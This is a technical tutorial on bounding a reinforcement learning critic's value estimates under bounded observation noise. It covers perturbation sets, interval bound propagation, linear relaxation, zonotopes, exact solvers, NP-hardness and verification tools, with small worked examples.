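# Bounding a Critic's Value Estimates under Observation Noise in Deep Reinforcement Learning

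## Critics, noisy observations and the question a verifier is asked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to choose the agent's actions and to estimate how well those actions will turn out. The network that makes the estimate is called the critic. Its inputs usually come from sensors, which are noisy, and its estimate for one reading may be far from its estimate for a slightly different one. A verifier is a program that considers all the readings the noise allows at once and computes an interval containing every value the critic could output for them. A user can often tell from this interval whether the estimate ever drops below a chosen level. The interval does not show whether the agent's actual reward stays above that level, and most of the difficulty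 of the subject is in relating the estimate to the reward.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for a walking robot might consist of joint angles and speeds. The agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the state.

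The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects, with later rewards discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now, and an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Since the environment may be random, most of the theory concerns the expected return.

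Many reinforcement learning agents use two networks, an actor and a critic. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller et al., 2024) starts from a standard algorithm with this design, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which handles continuous actions such as motor torques. The actor μ maps an observation to an action, and the critic Q maps a state and an action to a single number that estimates the discounted future reward. As *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes, training moves the critic's output towards the target r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)), where r is the reward just received, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. Because the target includes the critic's own estimate of later rewards, an error in that estimate feeds into the next one. The actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly. An agent with only a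 few possible actions does not need an actor. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

### Three quantities that share the name "value"

The critic's output is the first of them and the only one that a neural network verifier handles directly. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) defines the Q-value as an expected sum of discounted rewards, but uses "Q-values" to mean a network's approximation.

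The expected sum itself depends on the policy and the environment, whether or not anyone has trained a critic. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses J(π) for the expected return of policy π from its starting states, V^π(s) for the expected return from state s, and Q^π(s, a) for the expected return after taking action a in s and then following π. All three definitions assume that the agent observes the state correctly.

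Then there is the worst-case return, the lowest expected return that the agent can receive when the noise works against it at every step within a fixed limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this quantity its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. They add two things to the ordinary process: a set B(s) of allowed observations for each state s, and an adversary ν that picks one observation ν(s) from that set. The agent acts on ν(s). The environment still moves on from the true state s, so the noise does its damage only through the action. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value Ṽ satisfies

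Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of r + γṼ(s′), with the action drawn from π(ŝ).

Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the worst-case value. Finding the most harmful noise is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the adversary as the agent and the reward's sign reversed.

The smallest example from Zhang and colleagues shows how much a critic's estimate can differ from the return under noise. It has three states, two actions and γ = 0.99, and the noise may make any state look like any other. The best policy without noise earns 1 at every step, so its expected return is 100. If the noise always shows the wrong state, the same policy chooses the wrong action every time, and its return falls to the worst case of 0. A perfect critic for the noise-free policy would value each of those wrong actions at 99, because its estimate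 covers one mistake followed by correct observations forever. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability ignores the observation, so its expected return is 50 with or without noise. Zhang and colleagues also use this example to show that, under noise, a random policy can beat every deterministic one in at least some state, and that sometimes no policy is best in all states.

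They also bounded the drop from the noise-free return to the worst-case return by a constant times the change that noise can cause in the policy's action probabilities. Andam and colleagues found the constant incorrect and replaced it with 2·R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible absolute reward. In the corrected bound, the change in probabilities is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over the states the agent visits. For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the constant is 20,000. The return must lie between −100 and 100, so it can drop by at most 200, and the bound is tighter than that only when the average change is below 0.01.

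A critic can also target the worst-case return directly. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) train a "worst-attack critic" by replacing the usual training target with one that assumes the worst action that noise could induce in the next state. Its output is again an estimate. *CROP* (2021) addresses the return without using a critic as an intermediate step, and its certificate is defined as a lower bound on the cumulative reward under perturbation at every time step.

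### The perturbation set

To compute anything, a verifier needs a precise limit on the noise. The commonest is the ε-ball in the maximum norm: every entry of the observation may be off by at most ε. That suits images, where all pixels share one scale. A robot's observation mixes metres, radians and newton-metres, and a single ε would be too generous for some sensors and too strict for others. Zhang and colleagues normalise the entries first. Everett and colleagues give each sensor its own limit instead, and define the ball around s₀ as all states s with

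‖(s − s₀) / ε‖ₚ ≤ 1,

where the division goes entry by entry. For p = ∞ the set is a box with |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for each sensor i, and εᵢ = 0 marks an entry that the agent knows exactly. Smaller p cuts off the corners, where many sensors are far out at once.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it fits no such box. Everett and colleagues note that full protection would need ε = ∞ and propose truncating the distribution instead. If σ is the standard deviation from the sensor's datasheet, ε = 2σ covers the error with 95% confidence. That figure holds for one reading from one sensor. With ten independent sensors, all ten errors fall inside the box only about 63% of the time, and restoring 95% takes about 2.8σ for each. Over a long episode, some reading will almost certainly fall outside. The guarantee therefore holds only if the noise stays in the box. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement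 Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (2023) keeps the full uniform or Gaussian distribution and bounds the expected reward under it, so its bounds apply to the average over the noise rather than the worst case.

Small observation errors matter because a network is locally close to a linear function, where their effects can add up. If the output changes by wᵢ per unit of input i, the worst error in the box shifts it by the sum of all εᵢ|wᵢ|. The simulated Humanoid robot has 376 inputs. If each wᵢ has size 0.1 and each εᵢ is 0.075, the worst shift is 2.8. Independent random errors from the same box mostly cancel, and they typically shift the output by about 0.08. If two actions have nearly equal values, the worst shift easily reverses their order.

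In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary Humanoid agent averaged a reward of about 5,271 without noise and 5,648 under random noise, but 884 under the strongest attack they tried. A DQN agent for the video game Pong fell from the best possible score, 21, to the worst, −21, when the attack could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range. Testing with random noise would have missed the Humanoid failure, which is the practical reason to consider the whole set of possible observations.

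### The general query and its special cases

Let x be the true state and e the observation error. The agent observes x + e, the actor outputs μ(x + e), and the environment applies this action in state x. The critic's estimate for that event is

Q(x, μ(x + e)).

The true state x enters this expression twice, once as an input to the critic and once through the actor, while the error e enters only through the actor. The general query is to find the expression's lowest and highest values over all allowed pairs of x and e. The interval between them is the critic range.

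Suppose first that the verifier knows the true state s, as in a simulator. Then x = s, only the observation varies, and the query becomes the range of Q(s, μ(s + e)). Zhang and colleagues use this form to attack agents, searching for the observation that leads to the action the critic rates lowest in the true state. An earlier attack used a false observation ŝ and followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, μ(ŝ)). That expression gives the value for an agent that is really in ŝ, rather than one that is in s and observes ŝ. Zhang and colleagues call this a glitch and found the corrected version more successful.

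An agent in operation, by contrast, has access to its observation o but not to the state x. Substituting x = o − e gives Q(o − e, μ(o)). The action μ(o) is now fixed, so the verifier only has to analyze the critic. Because the ball is symmetric, x ranges over the ball around o. Everett and colleagues work in this setting with a DQN. For each action, they compute a lower bound on its value over all states that the observation allows, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound.

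Setting e = 0 leaves Q(x, μ(x)) for x in some region of states. This describes an agent with perfect sensors that might start anywhere in the region. It is a reasonable case to ask about, but it includes no observation noise, even when the region is an ε-ball.

To illustrate the differences, suppose an agent at position x on a line tries to reach 0 in one step. Its actor is μ(o) = −o, and its critic is Q(x, a) = 10 − 4|x + a| − |x|, which penalises the distance left after the step and, less heavily, the distance before it. Let the state or observation at the centre be 1, and let ε = 0.5.

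| What varies | Expression | Critic range | Always at least 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only (x = 1) | 9 − 4\|e\| | 7 to 9 | yes |
| True state only (o = 1, action −1) | 10 − 4\|x − 1\| − x | 6.5 to 9 | no |
| State, without noise (e = 0) | 10 − x | 8.5 to 9.5 | yes |
| State and error independently | 10 − 4\|e\| − x | 6.5 to 9.5 | no |

The noise-free query gives the most reassuring result, since an agent that sees its position correctly always lands on 0. Anyone who fed the noisy observation to both networks would compute exactly that row and conclude that noise does no harm beyond the small distance penalty.

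Methods that pass whole sets through the networks require the same care. Wendl and colleagues form a ball around a state, enclose the actions the actor could output there, and give the critic the product of the two sets while tracking which action belongs to which perturbed state. The result encloses Q(x, μ(x)) over the ball, which is the expression without observation noise, so it may not contain every value of Q(s, μ(s + e)).

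### Thresholds, soundness and completeness

In practice, the user often has a reward threshold τ and wants to know whether Q(x, μ(x + e)) ≥ τ for every allowed x and e. A single counterexample, a pair (x, e) with a value below τ, disproves the claim. Andam and colleagues impose a condition of the same form on the worst-case return, J(π^wc) ≥ d, but J(π^wc) depends on the environment, so analyzing the networks alone cannot show whether the condition holds.

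Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call a question "step-wise" if it concerns one evaluation of the policy and leaves out how the environment reacts. The threshold question is step-wise. It reflects the future only through the critic's estimate, which is why Everett and colleagues regard the value function as a first step towards certificates that account for feedback.

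A verifier may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the answer is "true", and complete if the answer is "true" whenever the property holds. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is also complete, but its "true" does not prove that the property holds.

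Most methods for bounding a critic are sound but incomplete, because computing the exact range is intractable for large networks. Such a method returns a number that the critic's value cannot fall below for any allowed pair. If this lower bound is at least τ, the claim holds. In the first row of the table, a computed bound of 6 would be sound but too low to prove the claim for τ = 7, even though the claim is true.

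In the 2026 edition of the annual competition for these tools, a verifier earned 10 points for correctly proving or refuting a property, earned nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong verdict (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The same edition introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification language that can state properties of several networks together, such as an actor that feeds a critic. Under the old format, a user had to merge the two into one network, with an extra connection to carry x past the actor to the critic.

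Soundness in this sense concerns an ideal network that computes with real numbers. A computer rounds, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and still fail to bound the output of the deployed one. They then built deliberately malicious networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular hardware or software environment triggers, and every verifier they tested missed it. For an ordinary critic the rounding differences are usually small, but if the proven lowest value is exactly τ, even a small difference could put the deployed critic's output below τ.

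## How a verifier bounds the output of a critic

Bounding the critic's output is easiest when the agent has already chosen its action, because then only the true state varies and the verifier needs to analyse only the critic network.

The critic network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. Each hidden neuron then applies an activation function to the result, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The ReLU's input z is called the neuron's pre-activation. Without ReLUs, the critic would be a linear function of the state, and the signs of its coefficients would determine which corner of the noise box gives the lowest value. With ReLUs, the function bends wherever a pre-activation crosses zero, and bounding methods differ mainly in how they handle these bends.

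A critic with two hidden neurons is enough to compare them:

Q(s, a) = 10 − ReLU(s − a) − ReLU(a − s).

The state and action here are single numbers, and the value drops by 1 for each unit of distance between them. If the action is 0 and the noise allows any true state s from −1 to 1, the pre-activations are s and −s, and the critic reduces to 10 − |s|. Its exact range is 9 to 10.

### Interval bound propagation

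The method that needs the least computation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and passes them through the network layer by layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) represents the limits on a linear layer's inputs as a centre c and a radius r. The outputs then have centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The radius uses absolute values because an output is furthest from its centre when every input is at whichever end of its range moves the output in that direction. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so limits l and u on its input become limits ReLU(l) and ReLU(u) on its output. The same rule works for tanh and the sigmoid.

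In the example, both pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 1. The last layer subtracts the two outputs from 10, so the verifier computes a range from 8 (10 − 1 − 1) to 10 (10 − 0 − 0).

The critic could output 8 only if ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) were both 1, but they always add up to |s|, which is at most 1. On a plot with one ReLU output on each axis, the reachable pairs form the two edges of the unit square that meet at the origin. The intervals allow the whole square, and the bound of 8 comes from the opposite corner, (1, 1), which no state reaches. With a reward threshold of 8.5, the verifier would have to return "unknown", although the critic never outputs less than 9.

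The error can grow in a deeper network because each layer starts from the box computed by the previous one. Gowal and colleagues describe the bounds as quite weak for general networks, so they train the network to make its interval bounds tight. This is practical because the method takes only about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network. In *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the method during training to a radio link under deliberate interference. Their agent measures the jamming power with a bounded error. They pass the resulting intervals through value networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and obtain a range of values for each available action.

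A verifier can bound the difference between two outputs, such as the values of two actions in a DQN, more tightly by merging the subtraction into the last linear layer before computing any limits, as Gowal and colleagues do. Suppose Q₁ = h and Q₂ = h − 1, where the last hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 2. The separate intervals for Q₁ and Q₂ are 0 to 2 and −1 to 1, which overlap, so they cannot show that Q₁ is always larger. With the subtraction merged, the h terms cancel and the bound on the difference is exactly 1.

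### Linear relaxation

The same cancellation can work through the whole network if the verifier keeps each neuron's dependence on the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, do this with an algorithm they call Fast-Lin. It treats a ReLU in one of three ways, depending on the limits l and u of its pre-activation:

- An active neuron has l ≥ 0, so its output is simply z.
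- An inactive neuron has u ≤ 0, so its output is 0.
- An undecided neuron has l < 0 < u. Fast-Lin encloses its output between two parallel lines:

uz / (u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The upper line joins the points on the ReLU's graph at z = l and z = u. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin.

To bound the critic from below, the verifier works backwards from the output to the input. It replaces each undecided neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient in the output is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. Doing this for every hidden layer leaves a linear function of the state that does not exceed the critic's output anywhere in the perturbation set.

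Both neurons in the example are undecided, with l = −1 and u = 1, so the lines have slope 1/2. Both have coefficient −1 in the output, so the lower bound uses their upper lines:

Q ≥ 10 − (s + 1)/2 − (−s + 1)/2 = 9.

The terms in s cancel, because a change in s that raises one pre-activation lowers the other by the same amount. Interval bound propagation loses this information at the first layer. The verifier uses the lower lines for the upper bound, which gives Q ≤ 10 − s/2 + s/2 = 10, so linear relaxation recovers the exact range.

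The method can give a looser bound when the example is not symmetric. If the true state can be anywhere from −1 to 3, the exact range is 7 to 10. The slopes become 3/4 and 1/4, and the lower bound is still exact at 7. But the upper bound is now 10 − s/2, which equals 10.5 at s = −1, while intervals give the correct 10. A verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one. It can also choose a different lower line, since any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. With slope 0 for both neurons, the upper bound returns to 10. α-CROWN refines the method by adjusting these slopes with gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

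The verifier needs the pre-activation bounds l and u for each neuron before it can draw any lines. Fast-Lin computes them with the same procedure it uses to bound the critic's output. Pre-activations in the first hidden layer are linear functions of the state, so their bounds are exact. The algorithm then treats each neuron in the second layer as the output of a smaller network, and does the same for each later layer.

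### The closed-form lower bound

Everett and colleagues adapted Fast-Lin to value networks and to noise limits that differ between sensors. For a network with m layers, they write the linear lower bound on one action's value as A₀s + Γ. The row vector A₀ comes from multiplying the weight matrices together from the output backwards, with each ReLU replaced by its slope:

Aₖ₋₁ = Aₖ Wₖ Dₖ₋₁.

The recursion starts from Aₘ = 1. Dₖ is a diagonal matrix with an entry of 1 for an active neuron in layer k, 0 for an inactive one and u/(u − l) for an undecided one, and D₀ is the identity matrix. The constant Γ collects the biases and the offsets of the upper lines:

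Γ = bₘ + Σ Aₖ(bₖ − Hₖ), summed over the hidden layers k = 1, …, m − 1.

An entry of Hₖ equals l if the neuron is undecided and has a negative coefficient in Aₖ, and 0 otherwise.

The remaining step is to find the lowest value of A₀s + Γ over the ball of possible states around the observation o. Any such state has the form s = o + ε ⊙ y, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and y has p-norm at most 1. Only the term (ε ⊙ A₀)y depends on y. Its lowest value over the unit ball is, by definition, minus the dual norm of ε ⊙ A₀, and the dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The bound is therefore

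Q_l = A₀o + Γ − ‖ε ⊙ A₀‖_q.

For the box-shaped noise set, p = ∞ and q = 1, so the last term is the sum of all εᵢ|A₀ᵢ|, which is the most that noise within the box can shift a linear function. For p = 1, the dual norm is the maximum, so the last term is the largest εᵢ|A₀ᵢ| and depends only on the most damaging sensor.

In the two-neuron critic, A₁ is (−1/2, −1/2) and the first layer's weights are 1 and −1, so A₀ = −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. Both entries of H₁ are −1, and each neuron contributes −1/2 to Γ. The bound is 0 + (10 − 1/2 − 1/2) − 0 = 9, as before.

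Everett and colleagues note that the bound is exact when no neuron is undecided, because the relaxed network and the real one are then the same linear function on the whole ball. They also identify a flaw for p < ∞, where first sorting the neurons using the box around the ball can leave more of them undecided than using the ball itself would. The final step uses the ball, but it cannot correct the earlier sorting.

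The calculation needs no optimisation software. According to Weng and colleagues, multiplying the layers' weight matrices takes most of the computation, and the total time grows only polynomially with network size. They certified image classifiers with more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core. A critic for a control task is often far smaller, and Everett and colleagues recompute the bounds at every decision.

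### Zonotopes

Another way to track the dependence between neurons is to propagate a set that preserves it, such as a zonotope, through the network. A zonotope has a centre c and a matrix G whose columns are its generators. It contains every point c + Gβ for which all entries of β lie between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same entry of β vary together. A box of possible states around o is the zonotope with centre o and one generator per sensor.

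Linear layers cause no loss at all. The layer maps the centre to Wc + b and the generators to WG, and the result is exactly the set of outputs. A ReLU does cause a loss if its neuron is undecided, since the image of a zonotope under a ReLU is usually not a zonotope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the undecided neuron's output h as

h = λz + μ + μβ_new, with λ = u / (u − l) and μ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

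The first term is the pre-activation, scaled down by the slope. The remaining terms allow an error between 0 and 2μ, using a new entry of β specific to this neuron. Singh and colleagues proved that, among enclosures that change one neuron at a time, the one with this slope has the smallest area in the plane of z and h. Their system, DeepZ, has a similar rule for tanh and the sigmoid.

For the example, write s = β₁. Both neurons have λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4, so their outputs are

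h₁ = 1/4 + β₁/2 + β₂/4 and h₂ = 1/4 − β₁/2 + β₃/4.

Subtracting both from 10 gives 9.5 − β₂/4 − β₃/4. The shared β₁ cancels, so the range is again 9 to 10. In general, the verifier computes the final interval as the output's centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its generators.

The result agrees with linear relaxation because the formula for h describes the strip between Fast-Lin's two parallel lines. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ and Fast-Lin were equally precise on the digit classifier used to compare them. The forward direction has a practical advantage when another network follows, because the zonotope still relates each output to the original noise. Wendl and colleagues rely on this when they pass a set of states and the matching set of actions to a critic.

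Every undecided neuron adds a generator, and the work for each ReLU grows in proportion to the number of generators. More noise leaves more neurons undecided, so it slows the calculation and loosens the bounds. Analysing the largest digit classifier that Singh and colleagues tested, which had 88,500 hidden neurons, took an average of 133 seconds per image. To allow for floating-point error, DeepZ also rounds lower coefficients down and upper ones up, and adds a margin for changes in the order of additions. Singh and colleagues note that Fast-Lin lacks this protection.

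### Exact methods

The methods so far replace a bend with something simpler, while exact methods consider both sides of it. If the verifier fixes every undecided neuron as either active or inactive, the critic becomes linear on the states that fit this pattern, and a linear program finds the lowest value there. A linear program is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves even large ones efficiently. The difficulty is that the number of patterns can double with each undecided neuron, so thirty undecided neurons can produce about a billion patterns.

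A mixed-integer program hands the choice of pattern to a solver. Each undecided neuron gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and its output h satisfies four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 0, these constraints force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. With δ = 1, they force h = z and z ≥ 0. The example has two neurons, so there are four combinations of δ values. If both neurons are active or both are inactive, the only possible state is s = 0, where Q = 10. The two mixed combinations cover the positive and negative states, and the lowest value of Q in each is 9.

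If δ can also be fractional, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. The constraints then confine each undecided neuron to a triangle, above both 0 and z and below the previous method's upper line. This triangle lies inside Fast-Lin's strip, so the linear program's lower bound is at least as high as the closed-form one. Everett and colleagues give the order as exact minimum ≥ linear program ≥ closed form. The table adds the case where the state ranges from −1 to 3, in which the methods differ more clearly.

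| Method | Range for s from −1 to 1 | Range for s from −1 to 3 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 8 to 10 | 6 to 10 | about two network evaluations |
| Linear relaxation, parallel lines | 9 to 10 | 7 to 10.5 | products of weight matrices |
| Zonotope | 9 to 10 | 7 to 10.5 | one more generator per undecided neuron |
| Linear program | 9 to 10 | 7 to 10 | an optimisation for each bound |
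| Exact | 9 to 10 | 7 to 10 | exponential in the worst case |

Linear programs can be slow too. For a digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues needed 0.156 seconds per image to find the largest noise limit they could certify with Fast-Lin, and 20.8 seconds with linear programs. Gowal and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi for exact checks of moderately sized image classifiers, with a limit of ten minutes per image. When the solver ran out of time, they used the linear program instead.

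Constraint solvers approach the same problem by checking whether any state in the perturbation set gives Q < τ. If such a state exists, the solver returns it as proof. These solvers handle the linear constraints first and split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. To find the critic's lowest value, the user repeats the check with different values of τ, each time halving the interval that contains the minimum. These solvers were slow at first. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, an influential solver from 2017, could take a few hours to check one data point on a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons.

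Branch and bound combines case splitting with the fast bounds. The verifier computes a bound for the whole perturbation set, and if that is too low to prove the claim, it splits the set or considers separately the cases where one undecided neuron is active and inactive. It then bounds each part and discards any whose bound reaches the threshold. Splitting the example at s = 0 decides both neurons in each half, after which even plain intervals give 9 to 10. How much splitting tightens the bounds on larger critics has to be measured, but in the worst case the number of parts can grow exponentially, as Marzari and colleagues explain.

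### Why the exact problem is NP-hard

The Reluplex paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, where "fast" means in time polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

A short construction shows why. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses is a classic NP-hard problem. Now let each xᵢ be a network input between 0 and 1, and build a critic whose output is the sum of two kinds of term:

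- xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) for each variable. This is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1, and positive in between.
- One ReLU for each clause, which for the clause above is ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). At inputs of 0 and 1, it is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

No term is negative, so the critic's lowest output is 0 if the formula has a solution and positive otherwise. Anyone who could always compute the exact minimum quickly could solve every such formula. The network needs only one hidden layer, since xᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) for inputs between 0 and 1.

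Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Lower bounds are no easier, because negating the output turns a maximum into a minimum. This is why the fast methods, though sound, have no general guarantee on how loose their bounds are.

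Restricting the input to a few dimensions does not help much either. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and n neurons per hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. For a critic with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and four uncertain inputs, that is 256⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Froese and colleagues showed that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible strategy in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how long logic problems take to solve. If the network may be arbitrarily deep, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) extends the hardness result to networks with randomly perturbed weights, so the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights.

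These results describe the worst case for a network of a given size. Within a small noise box, most neurons often stay either active or inactive throughout, and an exact method may then finish quickly. This speed is not guaranteed, however, and an agent that has to act within milliseconds needs a method with a predictable running time.

### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

Few users need to program any of this themselves. Verification tools commonly read networks in ONNX, a file format that the main deep learning libraries can export. The user supplies limits on each input and a condition on the output, and can fix the critic's action by setting the lower and upper limits of each action input to the same value.

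Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the α,β-CROWN tool finished first in that year's competition, and Ladner and colleagues report the same result for 2026. The tool combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Its developers list support for convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, transformers, and activation functions including ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and trigonometric functions, which together cover almost any critic in current use.

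CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, came fourth in 2025 and sixth of 13 in 2026. It propagates zonotopes and splits both inputs and neurons. In 2026, its team entered benchmarks that include fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with ReLU and sigmoid activations. CORA can also analyse a network that controls a physical system over time, and Wendl and colleagues use it to train their agents.

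Marabou is a constraint solver that grew out of Reluplex. It came second in the 2023 competition but does not appear in the 2025 or 2026 rankings. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes it as sound and complete for networks built from linear and piecewise-linear parts, such as ReLU and maximum. It supports more than ten types of nonlinear constraint in all, and handles the sigmoid and tanh by refining an approximation step by step. Users can also enter constraints by hand to describe a network that does not fit the ONNX format. When Marabou finds that no counterexample exists, it can produce a proof that a separate checker verifies, although only some of its features support proof production. Marzari and colleagues list both Marabou and α,β-CROWN as tools that users can apply to trained reinforcement learning networks without substantial reformulation.

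The field is also becoming easier to enter. Researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

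## Bounding actor and critic together to decide a reward threshold

Once the agent has acted, the verifier only has to bound the critic. Before that, noise can also change the action, because the actor chooses it from the noisy observation. A verifier could bound only the actor, computing every action that the noise could cause and accepting the agent if these actions lie close together, but this test ignores the reward. Some measures of robustness also consider only the actor. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines, for each state, the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at the true state and at any allowed observation. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. The paper's measure therefore depends on the policy and the noise, but not on the reward.

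### Why the actor's range is not enough

Suppose that an actor copies its observation, μ(o) = o, and that the noise is at most 1. The action then lies within 1 of the true state s. How much this matters depends on the critic. Compare a gentle critic with a steep one:

- Gentle: Q(s, a) = 10 − |s − a|
- Steep: Q(s, a) = 10 − 20|s − a|

Without noise, both critics give a value of 10. With noise, the value can drop by 1 under the gentle critic, to 9, and by 20 under the steep critic, to −10. The value therefore stays above a reward threshold of 8 under the gentle critic but can fall below it under the steep one, although the actor and its range of actions are identical. Analyzing the actor alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

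Total variation distance is even less informative here. This actor puts all its probability on a single action, so the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes at all. An error of 0.001 therefore gives the same distance as an error of 1, under either critic.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that walks home past some rocks and a bomb. Two policies get home safely when the observations are correct, but one passes close to the bomb. Training can keep that policy's actions nearly constant under noise, but a very small deviation may still lead it to the bomb. Conversely, noise may change the action a great deal when all the available actions are about equally good.

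The missing quantity is the critic's sensitivity to the action, which can be bounded by a Lipschitz constant L. The critic's value changes by at most L per unit of action, so if noise moves the action by at most r, the value drops by at most L·r. In the example, r = 1 and L is 1 or 20, which gives the correct drops.

A related problem in control theory shows how much the second factor can matter. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, check a policy together with a certificate, a second network whose value must fall on average at every step. A valid certificate proves that the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state, with at least some required probability ρ. To extend a check from single states to the regions around them, they use the constant

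K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1),

where the three factors describe the sensitivity of the certificate, the system's dynamics and the policy. The 1 is there because the current state affects the next one directly as well as through the policy. The certificate must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state. For ρ = 99.9999%, that means a rise from 1 to a million, so K may be enormous even if the policy barely reacts to its input. Badings and colleagues reduce the problem by working with the certificate's logarithm, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8.

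### One query for both networks

Now let the true state vary as well. Suppose x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the error e is at most 1 in size, and the critic is the gentle one. The general query Q(x, μ(x + e)) becomes

10 − |x − (x + e)| = 10 − |e|,

so the true minimum is 9. The state cancels because the actor follows it: wherever the agent is, its action misses the state only by the observation error.

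A verifier cannot simplify a large neural network by hand like this. The easiest alternative is to bound the action first and then the critic's value. The observation x + e lies between −2 and 2, so the action does too. The verifier then gives the critic a box of states from −1 to 1 and a box of actions from −2 to 2, treating the two as independent, so the difference s − a ranges from −3 to 3. For the gentle critic, which is the two-neuron ReLU network from the earlier comparison of bounding methods, linear relaxation gives a lower bound of 7 over these boxes. Interval bound propagation gives 4, because it allows both ReLUs to reach 3 at once.

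The bound of 7 is the critic's exact minimum over the two boxes, so a more powerful solver would not improve it. The critic takes this value at state 1 and action −2, but an agent in state 1 observes something between 0 and 2 and never chooses −2. The two-stage calculation is sound, since its boxes contain every pair that can occur, but it also includes many pairs that cannot. With the steep critic, including these impossible pairs loosens the bound much more, from a true minimum of −10 to a two-stage bound of −50.

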